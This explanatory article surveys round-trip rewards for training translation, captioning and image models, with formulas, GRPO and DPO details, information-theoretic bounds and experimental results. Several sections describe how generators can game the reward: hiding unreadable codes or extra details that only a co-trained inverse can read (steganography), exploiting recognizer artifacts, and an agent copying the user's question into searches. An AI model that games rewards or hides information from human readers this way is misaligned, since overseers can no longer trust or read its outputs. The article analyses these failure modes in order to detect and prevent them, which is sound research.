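# Inverse-model and round-trip rewards for training generative AI

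## What is a round-trip reward?

A round-trip reward is a training signal that scores a generative model's output by how much of the input a second model can reconstruct from it. A caption gets a high reward if an image generator can redraw the picture from it, and a translation gets one if a model translating in the reverse direction returns the source sentence. Researchers have trained translation systems this way since 2016. Since about 2025 they have applied the method to large language models and image generators, mostly where correct answers or human ratings are scarce.

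Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, used a round-trip reward for languages with little translated text, including Wolof, Dyula and Central Aymara. During training, a pretrained multilingual translation model turns an English sentence into, for example, Wolof, and then back into English. The reward is the chrF++ score, which measures how many short runs of characters and words the returned English shares with the original. If the original was "The well ran dry in March" and the Wolof left out the month, the returned sentence will probably lack it too, which lowers the score. No Wolof speaker rates the translations, and the researchers discarded the dataset's reference translations during training.

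### The formula

Call the model under training the generator, F. It maps an input x to an output y. The inverse model, G, maps y back to a reconstruction of x. If d measures the distance between two inputs, the reward is

r = −d(x, G(F(x))).

The reward −d reaches its maximum, zero, when the input comes back intact. The requirement that G(F(x)) be close to x is called cycle consistency. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) defines it strictly, requiring the distance d to stay within a fixed tolerance for every input. For training, the paper softens this requirement into a reward proportional to exp(−λd), which ranks outputs in the same order as −d.

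Often the inverse never has to write out a reconstruction. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so one can feed it y, then the true x word by word, and add up the log-probabilities of the words. Writing q(x | y) for the probability of the whole input, the reward becomes

r = log q(x | y).

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, chose this form for chemistry, where a trip may run from a molecule to a written description and back. Generating a full reconstruction for every candidate is slow, while computing the likelihood takes a single pass through the model. They also had no good ready-made way to measure the distance between a reconstruction and the original, since the usual text-overlap scores are a poor guide to whether two molecular formulas are chemically alike. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, use the same form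 for pictures. A model that handles both images and text takes in the generated picture, and the reward is the average log-probability it then gives to the words of the prompt. When a prompt asked for two cats and the picture showed five, the log-probability fell mainly on the word "Two".

The two forms are closely related. If q is a normal distribution of fixed width centred on G(y), then log q(x | y) is minus the squared distance between x and G(y), up to a scale factor and a constant.

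Some outputs don't contain enough information to recover the whole input. For example, many different sums have the answer 8. For such tasks, She et al. split the input into a known part and a hidden part, give the inverse the answer and the known part, and reward only the recovery of the hidden part. In a problem about red and blue balls, the inverse is given the total and the number of red balls and has to return the number of blue balls.

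The formula also rewards copying, since an English sentence "translated" into English can be recovered perfectly. Many systems therefore add a second term that scores the output on its own, apart from the reconstruction. Kong and colleagues add a format check and weight it so heavily that a malformed output can never outscore a well-formed one. *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2016) adds a language model's score for how natural the translation is in the target language.

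### Why it appeals

The formula doesn't include a correct y, so training needs only inputs. Xia and colleagues began by observing that neural translation systems needed tens of millions of human-translated sentence pairs, which are expensive, while text in a single language is almost unlimited on the Web. Chemistry has large databases of molecules with no matching descriptions or synthesis routes. For images, the expensive data are human preferences. In *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 866,000 comparisons between captions or between images without human raters.

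A second advantage, which Bahng and colleagues also point out, is that the round trip allows a comparison between two pictures, instead of between a long caption and a picture, which are different kinds of thing. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025) uses this advantage for a video generator that shows the result of a sequence of actions. An inverse model infers from the video which actions were taken, and the reward compares them with the actions the generator was given.

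The method doesn't need labels for the generator's own outputs, but the inverse still has to learn its task from other data, which can itself require labels. The inverse model above learned from videos with recorded actions, and Xia and colleagues started both of their translators on bilingual sentence pairs.

Systems that use this formula differ in how they compare the input with its reconstruction, whether they also train the inverse model, and how they use the score to update the generator.

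### Comparing the input with what comes back

Exact match is the strictest comparison and suits answers with one right form. She et al. use it for mathematics, where the inverse either recovers the hidden number or does not. It is too strict for sentences. In their example, a correct German translation of "The quick brown fox" comes back as "The fast brown fox", so a good translation loses reward because the inverse chose a synonym.

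Overlap scores such as chrF++ give partial credit, and the choice among them matters. Attia and Fikri changed only the reward and found that chrF++ improved their forward translations by 2.47 points on average, compared with 1.60 for BLEU, an older score based on whole words. However, they measured both improvements in chrF++, the same score they used as the first reward.

Embedding similarity is looser. A separate network turns each item into a vector, and the reward is how close the two vectors are, so "quick" and "fast" count as similar. Bahng and colleagues use DreamSim to compare images and SBERT to compare texts. The reward therefore misses any difference that the embedding doesn't capture. Other inputs have a natural distance measure. *EchoGen* (2026) turns a layout of labelled boxes into an image and back into boxes, then scores how far the boxes have moved. It does not supervise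 the intermediate image.

### Frozen, co-trained and independent inverses

A frozen inverse stays fixed while the generator trains. Kong and colleagues start with two copies of one language model and update only the copy that generates, while the other only scores. This keeps the scoring consistent throughout training, but it also leaves the inverse's mistakes uncorrected, and the generator may learn to exploit them. An output feature that raises the score this way without improving the output is a recognizer artifact.

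A co-trained inverse learns together with the generator, as in natural language autoencoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn a language model's internal activations into text and a second to turn the text back into activations. Continued training can correct the inverse's early errors, but the inverse can also adapt to whatever the generator produces. This makes hidden encoding (steganography) possible, where the output contains information that the inverse can use but a human reader cannot see or would misread.

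Several arrangements fall between the two. Kong and colleagues have an iterative variant that swaps the roles after each phase, so the newly improved model becomes the fixed scorer for the other direction. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which the part of a model that reads images scores pictures from the part that generates them. Attia and Fikri's system uses a single set of weights for both legs of the round trip, so the inverse cannot stay fixed during training. Their paper applies the training update to the return leg, the translation back into English, and the outward leg changes because it shares the weights.

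Researchers use an independent inverse, meaning an inverse model that has never trained on the generator's outputs, to test a round-trip score rather than produce one. If the inverse model used in training can recover the input but an independent inverse of similar ability cannot, the generator and its training partner have probably developed a private code. A frozen inverse that supplied the reward can't be used for this test, even though it never learned from the outputs, because the generator adapted to that particular model throughout training.

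### From a score to a better generator

When the output is continuous, as pixel values are, and the inverse is a neural network, developers can use calculus to trace the error at the end of the trip back through G into F. This gives the direction in which to change each of F's weights. The method doesn't work for text, because a language model draws discrete words from its predicted probabilities, and a word can't be made slightly different. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is why developers usually train language models on a reward by reinforcement learning.

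The basic tool for training the generator is the policy gradient. The generator samples several outputs, the round trip scores each one, and the update shifts each output's log-probability in proportion to its score, so outputs that score well become more likely. A co-trained inverse can instead learn by supervised training, because y is its input and x is the known right answer. Both the 2016 translators and natural language autoencoders train the inverse this way.

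Most recent systems use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of outputs for the same input and computes each output's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. PPO, the older standard algorithm, uses an extra model to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves memory, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

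Suppose four candidate translations of one sentence earn round-trip rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6. The squared deviations are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so the standard deviation is 0.224. Dividing each reward's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update makes the words of the first two translations more likely, with three times as much weight on the first as on the second, and makes the words of the other two less likely. A clipping rule limits how far any one update can move the probabilities.

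Adding the same amount to every reward in the group doesn't change the advantages. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that it isn't a problem for the likelihood form if some prompts are easy to predict without looking at the picture, because the prompt's own log-probability, log p(x), is the same for every picture in the group and cancels. The scale of the differences doesn't matter either. Rewards of 0.66, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.54 would give exactly the same four advantages as in the example, so GRPO gives small differences as much weight as large ones, even if the small ones are only noise in the inverse. If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the generator gets no training signal from the group.

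When GRPO trains both directions, each direction needs a group of outputs that can be compared fairly. *Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding* (2026) trains a model to describe a region of an image or video and to find the region again from the description. The method compares descriptions by the average success of the attempts to find the region from them. It compares each attempt only with others that used the same description, so a poor description does not count against the attempt.

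Reward alone can carry a generator a long way from normal language, and so GRPO also includes a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the generator's distribution over outputs has moved from that of a reference model, usually the generator as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps outputs in the range where the reward is accurate, and it stops the generator from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The best possible solution has a simple form,

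π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π is the generator's distribution and π_ref the reference model's. With β at 0.1, an output whose reward is 0.2 higher than another's gains on it by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4. A strange output that the reference model almost never produces stays rare unless its reward is very high.

A warm start, which is supervised training on example outputs before reinforcement learning, addresses the opposite problem. GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the generator already produces, so if they are all nonsense, there is nothing worth reinforcing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into this when they tried to skip the warm start.

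Preference optimization avoids reinforcement learning altogether. Bahng and colleagues take two captions of the same picture, redraw the picture from each, and mark the caption with the closer reconstruction as the winner. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains on such pairs with the loss

−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

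where y_w is the winner, y_l the loser and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the generator raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with the reference model as the baseline for both. Bahng and colleagues also used their pairs to train a separate reward model that scores a caption directly, with no redrawing. Either way, the slow reconstructions happen once, in advance. The drawback is that the pairs come from a fixed pool of outputs, and a generator that has moved on gets no scores for what it now produces.

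### Where the idea comes from

Researchers trained models on reconstructions before they used reconstruction as a reward. The wake-sleep algorithm of 1995 trained a network with two sets of connections, one leading from data to an internal representation and one leading back. In each of its two phases, one set produced something and the other learned to recover what had produced it. In 2016, Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch used a similar method for translation, called back-translation. They machine-translated real sentences from the target language into the source language and trained the forward translator on the resulting pairs. As in each phase of wake-sleep, only the second leg learns. (Back-translation can also mean translating a text back to check it, a practice Attia and Fikri trace to a 1990 tool for people who could not read the target language.) Later in 2016, Xia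 and colleagues introduced dual learning, which rewarded the first leg by training the forward translator according to how well the reverse translator could recover the source.

In 2017, CycleGAN applied cycle consistency to images, converting them from one style or subject to another without matched examples and training both directions by gradients. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), which describes a system trained partly by dual learning, already listed uses in question answering, image segmentation and face editing. A new wave of work began around 2025, in good part because capable inverse models now exist ready-made. The translation models of 2016 had to be built in pairs, whereas Kong and colleagues get both directions from one language model by changing the prompt, and Bahng and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3, a public image generator,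 unmodified. Round trips have also become less literal. In *R-C2*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues start from a model's answer to a question, infer the question from it, switch between the image and text versions of the same content, and reward the model if the answer comes out the same.

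## What does recovering the input prove about the output?

If an inverse model can recover the input from the output, the output must contain information about the input. The likelihood form of the round-trip reward, log q(x | y), averaged over many inputs, gives a lower bound on the amount of that information. The bound covers only the amount, so an output can satisfy it and still be wrong about the input or unreadable to a person.

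### The information bound

The entropy of the inputs, H(X), is the average uncertainty about which input one has, measured in bits. Four equally likely inputs have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which seeing the output reduces this uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains. Calculating H(X | Y) requires the true probability p(x | y) of each input given the output, which for a neural generator is usually out of reach. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, replaced it with q(x | y), the probability that an inverse model assigns. On average, no model can give the true input a higher log-probability than the correct distribution does, so

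I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x | y)],

where E is the average over inputs and their outputs. The second term on the right is the average round-trip reward. The difference between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(x | y) to q(x | y), averaged over outputs. In other words, the gap is the inverse model's own error, and it closes when the inverse's probabilities are correct.

Suppose a generator draws pictures for four equally likely prompts, and a recognizer always gives the true prompt a probability of 0.5. The base-2 logarithm of 0.5 is −1, so the pictures carry at least 2 − 1 = 1 of the prompt's 2 bits of information. The reward is the same in two different cases. If every picture clearly identifies its prompt, the pictures carry all 2 bits and the recognizer's probability is too low. If every picture fits two of the prompts equally well, the pictures carry exactly 1 bit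 and the recognizer's probability is correct.

The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes. A recognizer that gives the true prompt a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half also averages 0.5, but the bound drops to 0.26 bits. If the probability is always 0.1, the bound is −1.3 bits, which is useless because mutual information is never negative. Barber and Agakov got a few negative bounds from poor decoders when they applied the method to mobile-phone signals.

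The entropy H(X) doesn't depend on the generator, so training on the reward raises the guaranteed minimum. Barber and Agakov's algorithm alternates between improving the generator with q fixed and improving q with the generator fixed. Training with a frozen inverse uses only the first step. With a co-trained inverse, the reward can rise either because the outputs have become more informative or because the inverse has become better at recovering the input from them. Barber and Agakov also proved that the average reward is a lower bound on the average log-probability of an exact reconstruction.

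Rewards based on distance are a less reliable guide to how much information the output carries about the input. Barber and Agakov give the example of summarizing each point in a cloud by a single coordinate. The coordinate with the smallest squared error leaves many points hard to tell apart, while another, along which the points are less spread out, identifies each one exactly. A reward of negative squared distance would favour the less informative coordinate.

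Converting a reward into bits also requires knowing H(X), the entropy of the input, as *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) points out. Nobody knows the exact entropy of English sentences or photographs, but it is easy to calculate when the designer chooses the inputs. Chen, Duan and colleagues did this in *InfoGAN* (2016) with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. They gave the generator random noise and a code with ten equally likely values, and trained an inverse to recover the code from the image. The code's entropy was about 2.30 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the bound quickly rose to 2.30, so the images contained all the information about the code. An ordinary GAN, given the same code but no reward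 for using it, produced images with little information about it.

### Relabelling

Training in the InfoGAN experiment did not link code values to particular digits, so the perfect score did not mean that code 3 produced a 3. Chen and colleagues had to match values to digits afterwards. Even with the best matching, classifying digits by their codes gave a 5% error rate.

The same can happen with words. Suppose a generator draws a dog for the prompt "cat" and a cat for "dog", and a co-trained inverse has learned to call dogs "cat" and cats "dog". Every prompt is recovered and the reward is at its maximum. In general, if φ is any one-to-one reshuffling of the inputs, the generator can apply φ first and the inverse can undo it last, and the round trip works as well as before. Such reshuffling does not change mutual information. *Beyond Normal* (2023) includes a proof that mutual information stays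 the same under any continuous one-to-one transformation. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) showed the effect in practice with invertible networks, which lose no information and so all reach the highest possible mutual information. Some of them made images easier for a simple classifier to sort than the raw pixels were. The researchers trained others to make the images harder to classify, and these succeeded without losing any information.

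Also requiring realistic outputs doesn't rule out relabelling, as Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) explained in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*. CycleGAN imposes this requirement with a discriminator for each of its two image collections, which checks that the converted images look like real members. But a system meant to convert handbags into matching shoes could turn every striped bag into a checkerboard shoe and every checkerboard bag into a striped one. Both patterns still appear among the shoes, so the shoes look realistic as a group, and the return trip restores the original bag.

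*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) describes all the solutions for which CycleGAN's loss is exactly zero. A symmetry of the input data is a reshuffling that leaves the overall distribution unchanged. If a generator F and an inverse G have zero loss, then applying a symmetry before F and undoing it after G also gives zero loss. Conversely, any two zero-loss solutions differ by exactly one such symmetry. There are therefore as many zero-loss solutions as the input data has symmetries, and the loss does not favor the one people want.

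Moriakov and colleagues then trained CycleGAN to translate MNIST digits into MNIST digits, where the natural solution is to change nothing. The networks instead learned something close to a permutation of the digits, for example swapping 2s and 6s. In a second experiment, with two types of MRI brain scan, they flipped the trained system's outputs left to right. The loss rose only from 0.83 to 1.01, but the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely an image matches the true one, fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels. When they added a penalty for changing the input, the flip raised the loss from 0.46 to 2.31, but the accuracy of the unflipped translations improved only to 24.6 decibels. They advise against using CycleGAN in critical tasks such as medical imaging when the two kinds of image differ substantially.

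Galanti and colleagues propose that the method so often gives the intended result because the intended mapping is usually the simplest one, and networks of limited size can't represent the alternatives. They tested this by varying the depth of a network that turned men's faces into women's. With four layers, it failed to produce convincing women's faces. With six, the similarity between the original and converted faces was 0.27. With eight, the converted faces looked more like the target collection, but the similarity fell to 0.10. They also found that small networks trained only for realism, without a round trip, could keep inputs and outputs matched when converting faces or turning outline drawings into shoes, but not when converting handbags into shoes. So in some tasks the choice of network may matter more than the round trip.

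The weak point of this account is its assumption that natural data has few simple symmetries. Galanti and colleagues searched for one by training a network to map a dataset to itself while rewarding it for changing the images, and found none. The digit permutations of Moriakov and colleagues show that some data does have such symmetries and that networks can learn them without such a reward.

### When the mapping is unique

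A mapping is identifiable if every perfect solution to the training problem is the intended one. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, first proved that the difficulty is almost universal, because under mild conditions any continuous distribution has a symmetry that moves points but leaves the distribution unchanged. A bell curve, for instance, stays the same when reflected about its mean.

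Their remedy is to divide the data into labelled groups and require a match within each group. Two bell curves with different means have no reflection in common, so a mapping that has to respect both cannot reflect either. The formal condition is that, for any two separate regions of the data, at least one group must give the regions different probabilities. If a random pair of groups fails this condition with probability at most ρ, and there are I groups, the training problem identifies the mapping with a probability of at least

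1 − ρ^(I(I−1)/2).

Four groups form six pairs, so with ρ at 0.5 the chance of failure is at most 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. For digits, the labels are just the digit classes. For faces, Shrestha and Fu used CLIP, a public model that relates images to text, to label gender and hair colour automatically. The labels don't identify which input goes with which output.

On a task where the right answer is to rotate each digit by 90 degrees, the method's outputs differed from the correct ones by 0.11 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, compared with 0.27 for CycleGAN. For turning outline drawings into rotated shoes, the figures were 0.29 and 0.65. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) extended the guarantee to flow models, which gradually transform one distribution into another.

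Labelling every example can be expensive. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) proved in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* that one correctly matched pair can be enough to identify the correct mapping, if each part of the input affects only a few parts of the output, in a suitable pattern. This sparsity condition first limits the possible errors to reordering the coordinates and distorting each one separately. Matching the distributions then leaves only a finite number of these errors. Finally, a randomly chosen pair rules out all of them with probability one, because each would send almost every point to the wrong place.

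In a two-dimensional test, one pair cut the average error from 0.83 to 0.17. On the rotated digits, one pair gave an error of 0.20, against 0.60 for CycleGAN and 0.35 for the 2024 method with its labels. The shoe task needed ten pairs, which Shrestha and colleagues attribute to imperfect training and to real images meeting the sparsity condition only approximately. In an experiment translating between two kinds of single-cell measurement, the pair helped meaningfully only when combined with the sparsity term.

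All these theorems assume that each input has exactly one correct output and each output exactly one correct input. Translation and captioning violate this assumption because a sentence has many good translations and a picture many good captions. The results are therefore suggestive at best for language, but they do indicate that a little information about which input belongs with which output can achieve what no amount of round-trip training can.

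### Copies and unreadable codes

An exact copy of the input earns the highest possible reward, while most genuine translations, summaries and explanations score lower because they lose some detail. Copying is a risk when the input and output are both text, but impossible when they are different kinds of thing, such as a picture and a caption.

*Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026) trains an agent to look up information and rewards it if a model can reconstruct the user's question from the record of its searches. The method assumes that the best search is a lossless encoding of the question. But an agent could easily produce such an encoding by typing the question into the search box, even if it found nothing useful. A system built on this assumption therefore has to prevent the wording of the searches from revealing the question to the model that reconstructs it.

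An encrypted copy contains as much information as a plain one. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses this case to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure for an observer with limited computing power. An enemy's encrypted messages have high mutual information with its plans, but they are little help to someone who can't break the cipher. The paper instead defines usable information as the reduction in uncertainty that the best predictor in a given set can achieve. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a complicated enough encoding may contain a lot of information but very little that is usable.

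A round-trip reward measures how much of the information in the output the inverse model can use. If the output is meant for people to read, they may not be able to use the same information. A weak inverse model may also give a low score to a caption that any person would understand.

### False additions

Suppose an accurate, detailed caption of a red bicycle against a white wall adds that the bicycle belongs to a postman. If the remark doesn't affect how the image generator redraws the picture, the reward doesn't change. The mutual information doesn't change either, because adding something unrelated to the input doesn't remove any information the caption already contains about it. The reward depends on whether the output contains enough information for the inverse model to recover the input, so a false statement lowers it only if it makes the reconstruction worse.

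This means that training neither removes nor encourages harmless falsehoods. A generator that invents details before training will probably still do so afterward, and a KL penalty helps preserve this tendency.

Some falsehoods even raise the reward. For example, a photograph of a canal in Utrecht might have the caption "a canal in Amsterdam". If the image generator was trained on many more pictures of Amsterdam than of Utrecht, the wrong name may produce more accurate houses and bridges than the right one, and training will then reinforce the error. Researchers can look for statements of both kinds by reversing one claim at a time and measuring the effect on the reconstruction, but a claim that affects the reconstruction may still be false.

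### Outputs that should lose information

Many tasks require the generator to leave things out. A street map doesn't show parked cars or the time of day. Suppose eight equally likely photographs of a neighbourhood differ only in such details, so they all correspond to the same map. If the map leaves those details out, the best an inverse can do is choose among the eight at random, which recovers the right photograph 12.5% of the time. The best possible average reward is log₂(1/8), or −3 bits.

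If the inverse recovers the right photograph half the time, rather than one time in eight, the map must contain something that distinguishes the photographs, which a correct map would not. The excess is therefore evidence of an extra channel, as in a well-known CycleGAN experiment with aerial photographs and maps. This inference holds only if the eight photographs are equally likely. If only one of them was in the training data, the inverse could favour it because it had memorised it, without any help from the map.

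On such a task the reward favours dishonest generators, because an honest one cannot score above −3 bits, while one that hides details in its output can score higher if the inverse can read them. Moriakov and colleagues' analysis supports the same conclusion. It shows that zero loss is possible only if both mappings are invertible, and a correct map of this neighbourhood is not invertible.

A score that stops short of the maximum may therefore be a good sign, but it is hard to interpret. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) describes a network trained partly through a round trip to explain machine-generated proof certificates in ordinary language. The part of the round-trip loss that measures preserved meaning levelled off near 0.30 after ten of the fifty passes through the data. The paper attributes this to the limits of language, which can't easily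 convey details such as the exact order of a long sequence of states. That is plausible, but a weak inverse would produce the same plateau. Distinguishing the two explanations requires an estimate, independent of the round trip, of how much a correct output should preserve.

If developers can specify what a correct output should keep, they can reward recovering only that part. For example, a reward for maps could compare the roads and buildings in the original and reconstructed photographs and ignore the cars. This removes the incentive to hide the cars' positions in the map.

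### Inputs the inverse can guess

A capable inverse may assign a high probability to the input without making any use of the output. Language models do this readily, because they can predict ordinary sentences from general knowledge. The natural correction is to run the inverse a second time with no output to read, and subtract:

log q(x | y) − log q(x).

The difference measures how much the output helped. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a score of this form, which is negative when the model would predict better without what it was given.

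Suppose an inverse translator assigns "The cat sat on the mat" a log-probability of −6 bits given its translation and −8 bits without it. For "The cat sued the mat", the figures are −15 and −45. The first sentence has the higher uncorrected reward, but its translation contributed only 2 bits, compared with 30 for the second, so the first translation might be nearly worthless and still score well.

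The correction has no effect within a GRPO group, because log q(x) is the same for every output and cancels. It matters when someone compares scores across inputs. For example, a developer who keeps the best-scoring tenth of a set of translations as training data will mostly collect translations of predictable sentences unless the scores are corrected. Average scores reported as evidence of quality also need the correction.

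The corrected score's average is no longer a guaranteed minimum, because the score replaces the true H(X) with the inverse's estimate of the uncertainty about x. An inverse that predicts x poorly without seeing the output will overestimate that uncertainty. An output could then earn credit just for revealing that the input is a short English sentence about animals, if the inverse had given such sentences too low a probability.

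### Tying outputs to their meaning

In practice, developers combine the round-trip reward with other terms or constraints, each of which deals with some of these problems and leaves others.

A realism or fluency term discourages gibberish and visible codes. In translation it also discourages copying, since an English sentence is not fluent Wolof. It does less to preserve meaning. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied agents that pass a message through an intermediate language and are rewarded only if communication succeeds. Their language gradually drifted from ordinary usage. Rewarding sentences to which a language model assigned high probability reduced the drift somewhat, but words still drifted from their original meanings, and common grammatical words became too frequent. Adding another term that tied the sentences to images best preserved grammar and meaning,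 and made communication most successful.

Paired data provides the missing connection, because each pair shows what one input should become. One photograph of a cat paired with the word "cat" is enough to expose the swap of cats and dogs. Pairs also show the generator how much to leave out, which no reward for recovery can do. The image experiments of Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the generator doesn't need many pairs, although a handful can't settle the meaning of every word in a language.

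A frozen inverse that learned from human examples serves a similar purpose. It labels a picture of a dog "dog", so a generator that swaps dogs with another animal loses most of its reward. Relabelling is therefore much less of a concern for systems built on pretrained models than it was for CycleGAN, which started with no knowledge of either domain. The frozen inverse still rewards copies and harmless falsehoods, and because it doesn't learn, the gap in the information bound can grow as the generator's outputs become less like the inverse's training data.

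A length limit makes it impossible to copy a long input in full. It also discourages irrelevant additions, since a remark about a postman takes up space that could have described the bicycle. But it makes each remaining word more valuable, which increases the incentive to use words as a compact code. It also can't stop a generator from conveying a small amount of extra information through its phrasing. Identifying one of eight photographs takes only 3 bits, which a generator can supply by choosing among eight equally natural ways to phrase a sentence.

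## Does translating back improve translation?

In the main experiments between 2016 and 2026, translation systems trained on round trips improved by roughly one to five points on the standard scores. It is less certain that the round-trip reward helps more than the older method of using the reverse translator to make extra training pairs.

### Training pairs or a reward

Suppose a developer wants a better English-to-Wolof translator. Back-translation pairs real Wolof sentences with machine-made English versions, so the mistakes are all in the English and the translator still learns to write genuine Wolof. A round-trip reward starts from real English sentences instead. The translator writes its own Wolof and gets a score but no correct Wolof sentence to imitate.

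Both methods need a working Wolof-to-English model. Back-translation also needs Wolof text, while the reward otherwise needs only English text. This difference matters for languages with little writing online. Xia and colleagues also objected that nothing guarantees the quality of synthetic pairs. Training gives a nonsensical English sentence the same weight as a good one.

### Dual learning

Xia and colleagues began with two translators, initially trained on English–French sentence pairs, and two language models, one for each language. They trained the language models on ordinary text and then froze them. A round of training on an English sentence s goes as follows.

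1. The English-to-French translator proposes two French versions by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sentences at each word. The researchers avoided random sampling because it makes the training signal noisy and sometimes produces nonsense.
2. The French language model computes the log-probability of each version, r₁, which measures its fluency.
3. The French-to-English translator computes the log-probability of s given that version, r₂, which measures how well s can be recovered.
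4. The total reward is r = αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂, with α set to 0.005.
5. The English-to-French translator takes a policy-gradient step weighted by r. The French-to-English translator takes an ordinary supervised step towards producing s from each version.
6. The procedure repeats from a French sentence, with the roles reversed.

With α at 0.005, one unit of recoverability counts for as much as 199 units of fluency, so the fluency score mainly penalizes very unnatural French. Both scores are log probabilities, so every reward is negative. The published update therefore lowers the probability of both French versions, and lowers that of the worse one more. *Zero-Shot Dual Machine Translation* (2018), which used one multilingual model for both directions, subtracted the batch's average reward so that better-than-average translations became more likely. GRPO subtracts the group mean for the same purpose.

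Xia and colleagues trained one pair of translators on all 12 million sentence pairs in their dataset and another on a tenth of them. With the smaller set, dual learning raised English-to-French translation from 25.3 to 28.7 BLEU and French-to-English from 22.3 to 27.5. That French-to-English score equals what ordinary training achieved with all 12 million pairs. Adding synthetic pairs helped much less, and the scores rose only to 25.6 and 23.2.

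In the same experiment, the BLEU score of English sentences translated into French and back rose by almost 21 points, from 28.3 to 48.9, while the score of the translations themselves rose by only three to five. One of the paper's examples suggests why the round-trip score rose more. Before training, "the majority of the growth" became "la plus grande partie de la croissance" and came back as "most of the growth". Afterwards it became "la majorité de la croissance" and came back as "the majority of growth". Both French versions are good, but the second follows the English wording more closely, so it translates back more exactly. The new translation also rendered gas "schemes", meaning industrial projects, as "régimes", a word for diets, governments and pension schemes. Translating back turned this into "systems", which hides the mistake.

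In 2018, groups led by Guillaume Lample and Mikel Artetxe trained translation models without human-translated sentence pairs. They started from word vectors that earlier methods had aligned across the two languages, taught the model to restore scrambled sentences, and used its translations in each direction to make training pairs for the other. As in ordinary back-translation, each round trip trained only the second translation step. Microsoft's system in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* combined dual learning with a related method for human-translated pairs. The probability of a sentence pair equals both P(x)P(y | x) and P(y)P(x | y), so that method's training loss penalized the two translation models when the estimates of these products differed.

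### Round trips for low-resource languages

Attia and Fikri applied GRPO to two sizes of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For each English sentence the model samples four translations and then four return translations of each. The reward for a return translation is its chrF++ score,

chrF++ = (1 + w²)·P·R / (w²·P + R),

where P is the share of the returned sentence's short character and word sequences that also occur in the original, R is the share of the original's sequences that occur in the returned sentence, and w sets the weight on R. An omitted month lowers R and an invented one lowers P.

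The table gives chrF++ scores for the English-to-target translations, scored against human references on a test set. "Pairs" means training on back-translated pairs, and "reward" means training on the round trip with GRPO.

| Language | 600M: before | Pairs | Reward | 1.3B: before | Pairs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.4 | 27.3 | 28.1 | 26.0 | 28.6 | 28.7 |
| Wolof | 20.7 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 26.4 | 26.7 |
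| Dyula | 18.0 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 23.0 |
| Friulian | 45.8 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 51.7 | 50.8 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.1 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 44.3 | 47.2 | 44.8 |
| Russian | 48.8 | 53.3 | 52.8 | 50.1 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| Average | 33.5 | 36.2 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 38.4 | 38.2 |

(The paper prints averages of 34.9 and 37.6 for the untrained models, which don't match its own scores for the six languages.)

The round-trip reward improved translation in every language at both model sizes, by an average of 3.0 points for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger. Training on back-translated pairs worked about as well overall. The reward's one large advantage was in Dyula, a West African language, where it led by more than two points, while the pairs did better in Bhojpuri and Russian. Lample's unsupervised method was inconsistent. It had the best Friulian score with the smaller model but made Wolof and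 Bhojpuri translation worse than before training.

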